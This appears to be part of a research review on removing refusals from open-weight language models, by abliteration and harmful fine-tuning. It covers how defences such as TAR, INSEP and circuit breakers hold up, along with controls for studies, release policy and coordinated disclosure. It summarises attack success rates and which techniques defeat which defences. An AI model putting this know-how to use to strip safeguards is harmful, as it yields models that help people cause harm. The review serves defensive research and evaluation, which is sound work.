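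A more basic objection to all these defences is that testing a defence against the same fixed edit it was built to resist shows little about how it would hold up against an attacker who studies it and adapts. ReFAT, for example, was originally reported to cut attack success from 53% to 10%. In the new comparison, however, standard abliteration still produced a harm score of 0.73 on Qwen2.5-7B with ReFAT, compared with 0.80 without any defence. The two tests used different models, judges and implementations, so the new result doesn't refute the original, but it does show that the protection may not carry over to new conditions.

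Young cites another example, which tested abliteration against defences built to resist fine-tuning. An attacker who could choose the most effective of many versions of abliteration succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B with these defences, and 99% of the time without them.

Brugere and colleagues tried to account for attackers who adapt by calculating the direction from each defended model and giving the attacker some choice of settings. INSEP held up well under this test. Counting only the most damaging attack on each model lowered its score by 7%, compared with an average reduction of 36%. It also withstood an attacker who used prompts unrelated to its training data, though the prompts in most of the attacks largely overlapped with that data. The researchers did not test fine-tuning or an attacker who optimises the edit against the finished defence, and they claim only that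 INSEP makes attacks harder.

### What happens under deliberate fine-tuning?

TamperBench covers most of what that comparison leaves out. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Eight train the model further, on either harmful or harmless data, and the ninth alters its internal vectors while it runs. For each model-attack pair, they searched for the settings that did the most harm.

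They measured harm with StrongREJECT's graded score and counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, the search sometimes severely damaged the model. In one case, Qwen3-8B's replies still looked very harmful, but its accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%, so the model might not have been much use to an attacker.

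Every model reached a harm score above 0.74 out of 1 under at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful examples that resemble jailbreaks, was the most damaging attack in 14 of the 21 cases, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning did almost as much damage. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, but by less. In a smaller trial, size did not protect models from harmful fine-tuning, which raised Llama-3-70B's score to 0.93 and Qwen3-32B's to 0.86.

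Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had already released with defences, including ReFAT, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. None of those three clearly reduced harm after tampering. The largest improvement came from TAR, which simulates tampering during training and adjusts the weights to make tampering less effective. It lowered the worst harm score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

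Hossain and colleagues then themselves applied seven defences to three models. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' accuracy to between 7% and 9%, and the average harm score after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. Four others changed that average by no more than 0.04 on the two chat models. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

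The defences look more useful against weak attacks. Several were designed for milder threats than those in TamperBench, so the researchers also tried a short round of fine-tuning in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. Booster, tuned for this case, reduced the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on the Llama-3-8B base model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every version of the two defences they tuned still allowed a score of at least 0.82. Such a defence could help a company worried about a few bad examples in its own training data, but it would do little to stop someone deliberately trying to remove refusals.

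The two benchmarks complement each other, since TamperBench's nine attacks don't include abliteration. A defence may do well on only one of the benchmarks. Circuit breakers, for example, came second in the comparison by Brugere and colleagues but gave no clear protection against fine-tuning. Nobody has yet reported how INSEP, the best defence against abliteration, performs under fine-tuning.

### How long does tamper resistance last?

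Researchers often measure resistance by the number of training steps, or updates to the weights, that a model withstands. Papers that propose defences often claim resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other teams tested them, and that attackers have consistently undone leading safety-training methods within dozens of steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

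The gap probably reflects how people test their own work. A team that trains a model to resist one narrow kind of tampering tends to get good results when it tests that kind. Outsiders are more likely to try other kinds, and small changes to an attack can reverse the result.

Step counts are also a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Obtaining suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but it is unclear how much it would hinder an attacker.

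### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

All the defences so far are meant to preserve refusals in a model that still has the knowledge to answer. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning that knowledge, so that an attacker gains little by removing the refusals.

Casper and colleagues review evidence that is encouraging for some subjects. In a study led by O'Brien, who co-wrote the review, filtering the training data greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, and the model resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

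Filtering seems to work best when it removes most of a scientific field. It has been less effective for narrow topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss didn't work, which suggests that the details of the filter matter, but developers rarely publish enough about their filters to compare them closely. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Filtering also wouldn't prevent a model from forging the doctor's note, since any model that can write letters can do that.

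Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but not its ability to use information it is given later. The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the relevant text was in its context. This will matter more as models gain access to search tools. A developer also may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

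### Do newer models resist abliteration better?

Some users who edit models believe that developers have made their models harder to abliterate without saying so, either deliberately or as a side effect of other changes. In November 2026, Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer open-weight models, editing each model in several ways and then counting refusals on 972 harmful prompts not used in the editing.

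The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points, so a negative number means the newer model refused less often. The third column averages several methods that remove one or more refusal directions. The last column covers a broader edit, which changes the weights so that the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones.

| Older → newer model | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After the broader edit |
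|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

After direction-based edits, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. Most of these differences are hard to interpret because editing involves chance. When Young repeated the edits on the pair of small Qwen models, refusal rates typically changed by about 9 points, and in one case by 25. The 14.2-point increase after the broader edit disappeared in the repeat. Only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits was clearly larger than chance under both of Young's estimates of this variation.

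Some of the other increases have simpler explanations. The newer Qwen models refused more than the older ones by about the same margin before and after the edit, so they were not clearly harder to edit. The Gemma increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. The newer Gemma refused those requests 49.3 percentage points more often than the older one, but it refused requests from the public test sets 6.8 points less often.

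The OLMo result is more convincing because the two original models refused about equally often, and the increase appeared on both the public prompts and Young's own. The increase may have occurred because Olmo 3.1 learned a wider variety of refusals. Young cites a study of a much smaller OLMo model in which more varied refusal openings spread out the refusal signal and made removing a single direction less effective. This would fit the idea behind extended refusals, but Young didn't measure how spread out the signal was in Olmo 3.1.

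Olmo 3.1 resisted only direction-based edits. After the broader edit, it refused slightly less than its predecessor. An abliterated copy published by another user refused only 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% for Young's most compliant version. The refusals that remained in Young's experiment therefore reflect a limited search, and a more determined person could remove more of them.

### How many developers test for tampering?

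Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released in 2025. Only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss described a test in which the developer tampered with its own model. None mentioned training models to resist tampering. Six included passages on filtering or selecting training data for safety, though some concerned later stages of training and several were only a few sentences long.

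The count dates from October 2025, so it doesn't cover later models. Developers may also run tests they don't publish, but outsiders can't use those to judge a model. Casper and colleagues note that companies currently have little incentive to do this work.

They also suggest releasing models in stages, with limited access before the weights become public. This would let a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards or its plans while it still controls every copy. None of the ten reports mentioned a staged release.

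## How can a new study show that it adds something?

A new study has to compare its result with the most similar published result, in a test that could have shown them to be the same. The right comparison depends on whether the researchers claim to have found a mechanism behind refusal, a vulnerability, a defence or a better measurement.

| Claim | Nearest existing result, for example | Comparison that would separate them |
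|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The single refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues | Hold that direction's signal at its normal level and see whether the new mechanism still affects refusal |
| Vulnerability | The strongest published attack that needs the same access | Run both attacks on the same requests, with equal attempts and the same judge |
| Defence | INSEP against abliteration, or TAR against fine-tuning | Adapt the attack to each defence, then compare the harm and the abilities that remain |
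| Measurement | StrongREJECT for harmful answers, or XSTest for over-refusal | Apply both to the same models and ask people to label the cases where they disagree |

One paper can make several of these claims, and each needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues argued that models represent harm separately from refusal, and built a detector based on that idea. The detector could fail on new kinds of request even if the argument is right.

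In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban recorded each attack result with its target model, judge, access and number of attempts. For each defence, they recorded how much it reduced the model's usefulness, and for each mechanism, the exact model versions and the type of intervention. If a paper left out such details, they kept only a narrower claim without the numbers.

### Controls for a mechanism

If a model refuses less after researchers change its internal vectors, the direction they chose may not be the reason, because any change of that size might have had the same effect. Researchers can test for this by using a random direction instead. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates a model's internal vectors within a plane, and rotating them within a random plane had little or no effect in five of six models. But *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that steering in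 a random direction could raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. A later version of the paper gives the range as 1% to 13%.

The random directions used for comparison also have to resemble the model's own. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of 0.10 between the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgement. This is no evidence of a connection, because the vectors at that point in the prompt vary along only a few dimensions, and 5% of random directions that share this pattern exceed 0.41. Two directions drawn evenly from the whole space typically have a cosine of about 0.012, so using them as the baseline would make 0.10 look meaningful.

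The same control weakened one of Reblitz-Richardson's own results. Inserting arguments into GPT-OSS's reasoning changed whether it refused and moved its internal vector along the refusal direction. But the vector moved as far along about one in five of 500 random directions. Reblitz-Richardson therefore kept the change in behaviour as a finding and stopped counting the internal movement as support for it.

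Matched prompts help researchers avoid mistaking a topic for harm. One of Reblitz-Richardson's pairs consists of a request for help embezzling an employer's funds and a request for help managing them honestly. Both are about an employer's money, so a difference between their vectors is less likely to come from the topic.

A study that finds no effect needs a positive control, a change that should have an effect if the test works. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports such a control on Pythia, a family of small open models. The researchers erased directions calculated to matter for predicting particular concepts. Their test detected 79% and 100% of these erasures at two layers of one model, but only 7% at one layer of a larger model. In 93% of cases at that layer, the erasure damaged predictions of the concept less than other predictions, so the control had failed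 and a finding of no effect there would have meant very little.

### An invented case

Suppose researchers find a feature in a chat model that is active when the model refuses. They erase the feature's direction from the residual stream, and the number of refusals on 100 harmful requests, measured by phrase matching, falls from 95 to 60. They announce a new refusal feature, but at least three other explanations fit these numbers.

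The feature may overlap with the known refusal direction. Let $\hat{r}$ be the known direction and $f$ the feature's direction, both of length 1, with a cosine of $c$ between them. If the model's vector has a component of 7 along $\hat{r}$, and the rest of the vector has none along $f$, then erasing $f$ leaves

$$7 - c \times 7c = 7(1 - c^2)$$

along $\hat{r}$. With $c = 0.6$ this is 4.48, so the edit has also removed 36% of the known signal, which could be enough to stop many refusals.

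To test this, the researchers can erase the feature again while holding the component along $\hat{r}$ at its normal value in every later layer. If refusals return to about 95, the feature works through the known signal. It may still be a newly identified contributor to that signal, but that is a smaller claim. If refusals stay near 60, the feature affects refusal in some other way.

Subtracting the overlap from $f$ and repeating the edit is a weaker test, because the remaining part of $f$ could still affect the known signal in later layers. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites a study in which a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted how much safety the model lost. Removing the overlap from the vector didn't fully restore safety.

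Refusals may also drop because the edit damaged the model generally, since phrase matching doesn't count garbled text as refusal. The researchers should read the replies for coherence, test the model on harmless tasks, and erase other features that are equally active but unrelated to refusal. If erasing those features lowers refusal about as much, or if many of the new replies are garbled, damage is the better explanation. Erasing a direction drawn uniformly at random would be too weak a comparison, because in a vector of 4,096 numbers it removes on average only 1/4,096 of the squared length, so it would seem harmless even if larger edits did damage.

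The harmless tasks should cover more than knowledge. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark for the side effects of steering, found that steering models away from refusal often worsened their commonsense moral judgement, by up to 26%.

Finally, the model may still decline, but in words that aren't on the list. Asked for a forged doctor's note, it might now reply, "It would be better to speak to your employer." Khindkar and Povarova saw a shift of this kind, from formal refusals to evasions. To test for this, people can label all the replies without knowing which version of the model wrote them. If they find that 25 of the 35 apparent losses are still refusals, the number of refusals fell only from 95 to 85.

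A feature that passes all these tests may still look stronger than it is if the researchers picked it for its effect on the same 100 requests. Among thousands of features, some will do well partly by chance, so the final test needs new requests. A related mistake invalidated one of Zhang and colleagues' results. They had trained a probe on the same prompts they later scored with it, and it had learned to recognise individual prompts rather than the property they wanted to measure.

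### Controls for attacks, defences and measurements

A new attack can look better than an old one because it had more attempts, a more lenient judge or greater access to the model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many claims that one system is safer or one attack is stronger rest on unequal comparisons like these, or on scores that don't measure what they should.

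The way researchers select requests can also create an apparent effect. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request 30% of the time, and researchers include it because the model refused it once. If they use that refusal as the baseline, the answer rate will seem to rise from 0% to 70% on the next attempt even if they change nothing. Jordan chose questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries, but avoided this error by measuring the direct answer rate again in the main experiment.

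A study of a new defence can test it against an attack that adapts to it, not only against the edit it was built to resist. Studies of attacks and defences can also limit how much ability a model may lose, so that a broken model doesn't count as a safe one or as a successful attack. Hossain and colleagues found that the papers behind four well-known defences shared no standard evaluation, so readers couldn't tell from the results which defence was best. In their own benchmark, Hossain and colleagues searched 40 settings for each attack on each model.

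They judged lost ability mainly by MMLU-Pro. When that score fell by at least 10%, four other scores, including those for coding and following instructions, also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. A drop in MMLU-Pro is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but a stable score doesn't show that the other abilities are intact. A paper that claims its defence doesn't reduce a model's abilities should test those others directly.

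A new measurement needs human labels, because a second automatic judge may share the first one's errors. It also needs an estimate of how much its results could vary by chance. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The choice of statistical test can change a study's conclusion. In the encoded-prompt study, the four models' refusal rates for disguised harmful requests differed by up to 8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues first treated the models' results as independent and found that four identical models could easily differ that much by chance (p = 0.12). But all four had answered the same 100 requests, and hard requests are often hard for every model. When they accounted for this, a difference that large was unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.03), though it was still too small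 to rank the models.

### Saying what is new

These three sentences make different claims and need different evidence:

- "The refusal direction also controls refusal in this model" reports a known effect in a new model. Repeating the original tests is enough, and a failure would be just as informative.
- "Erasing the direction lowers refusal by 50 points, not 80, when people label the replies" gives a new estimate of a known quantity. It needs the old and new methods side by side on the same replies.
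- "This feature affects refusal without acting through the known direction" claims a new mechanism. It needs an intervention that holds the known signal constant.

The word "refusal" can make the difference hard to see. The invented paper might accurately report a new feature, a new model and a lower refusal rate, and still have found only another view of the direction Arditi and colleagues described.

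To check whether their study added something, Zhang and colleagues read the full text of eleven papers on attacks that transform prompts and of two over-refusal benchmarks. They looked for any that had sent harmless prompts through the same transformation and reported how often models refused them. They credit *Jailbroken* with running a harmless control in 2023, but it used only one prompt and scored ability rather than refusal. Their title therefore refers to "restoring" harmless prompts to these tests rather than introducing them, and they are careful to claim a gap only in the papers they checked.

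Claims that something is absent need similar care. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson's companion paper on methods, recommends stating the smallest effect that the test could have detected. In the comparison of refusal and moral judgement in OLMo-3, a cosine had to exceed about 0.46 to count as evidence of a connection. The test could not have distinguished a cosine of 0.3 from chance, so "we found no connection" would be a fairer summary than "there is no connection".

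### Plans and repeated runs

Researchers who decide how to analyse their data after seeing the results can choose the analysis that favours their idea, even without meaning to. Preregistration guards against this by having them publish their hypotheses and decision rules first. Reblitz-Richardson did so in a public repository, and dated every later change before recalculating the results it affected. The paper reports that, under those rules, it is "indeterminate" whether Qwen's refusals draw on broad moral content.

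The plan also predicted that the main experiment, with 42 pairs of requests, would be too small to settle the difference between refusal and judgement. Settling it would take about 140 pairs. Because this prediction was preregistered, readers can see that the uncertainty was expected and isn't an excuse invented after a disappointing result.

Preregistered studies can be larger when the experiment needs only conversations. Jordan cites one by Meincke and colleagues, with 126,000 conversations, in which seven persuasion techniques raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3% on average. Readers can also use the plans to see which results to trust less. In Fafuła's study of investment forecasts, for example, some results weren't confirmed as planned.

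Repeated runs reveal how much a result changes by chance. Zhang and colleagues found that repeating a condition moved the gap between harmful and harmless refusals by 1 to 6 points, and Young saw larger changes after repeating the edits themselves. But more repeats can't make up for too few requests. With $n$ requests and $m$ attempts at each, the standard error of an average answer rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{within}}^2/m}{n}}$$

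where $\sigma_{\text{between}}^2$ is the variance between requests and $\sigma_{\text{within}}^2$ the variance between attempts at the same request. Suppose these are 0.08 and 0.16. With 60 requests and 10 attempts each, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points. Doubling the attempts reduces it only to 3.8, while doubling the requests reduces it to 2.8. Jordan's experiment was in this position, since most of the variation came from real differences between the questions.

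Researchers can also use new requests to test whether a result depends on the original set. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 48 more pairs, of which 19 passed the same screening as the first 23. The new pairs showed a similar pattern for refusal, but there were too few to confirm on their own that refusal and judgement differ.

### What should researchers publish?

The main argument for publishing attacks in full is that others need them to check results and test defences. Hossain and colleagues released the code for their attacks, and their benchmark exposed weaknesses that the designers' own tests had missed. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of open-weight safety depends on openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

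However, a working attack also helps people who couldn't have built it, and nobody can recall it once it is public. Casper and colleagues note that users have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. One more edited copy of an old, small model therefore adds little danger, but the first edited copy of a much stronger model could add a lot, especially if its makers had also trained it in a hazardous field, as OpenAI did in its worst-case test of gpt-oss.

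It seems better to decide separately whether to release each thing a study produces. Reblitz-Richardson published the code and 336 files of measurements, but the release policy rules out depositing model weights. This does little harm to research, because readers can recalculate the statistics without an edited model. The policy gives limited protection, since anyone with the skill can repeat a well-known edit, but it avoids giving an edited model to people who couldn't make one themselves.

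Jordan plans to release the questions, the judged outcomes and the code, but not the models' raw replies to the harmful test sets. Withholding the replies keeps dangerous text out of circulation, but it also stops outsiders from judging them again, and a different judge might well reach a different verdict. Researchers could reduce this problem by sharing the replies privately with people who want to check the labels.

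Work on defences raises the same problem. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) omits the potentially harmful parts of its examples and warns that reversing the sign of a direction that makes a model safer could make the model less safe. Publishing such a direction can therefore also give readers a way to attack the model.

### Telling developers first

In coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the developer, agrees on a publication date and allows time for a fix. A fixed date prevents the developer from delaying publication indefinitely. For a jailbreak, the report should include the model version, the date, the full conversation, the number of attempts and how the researcher judged success, so that the developer can reproduce the result. If the attack works on several companies' models, the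 researcher should tell all of them, because a paper about one would expose the rest.

Advance warning is most useful for a hosted model, which the provider can fix before the paper appears. For an open-weight model, it can only help the developer prepare the next release. The developer would learn almost nothing new from a report that ordinary abliteration also works on its model. A private warning is much more valuable if the attack defeats a defence that an upcoming release relies on, because the developer can still postpone the release.
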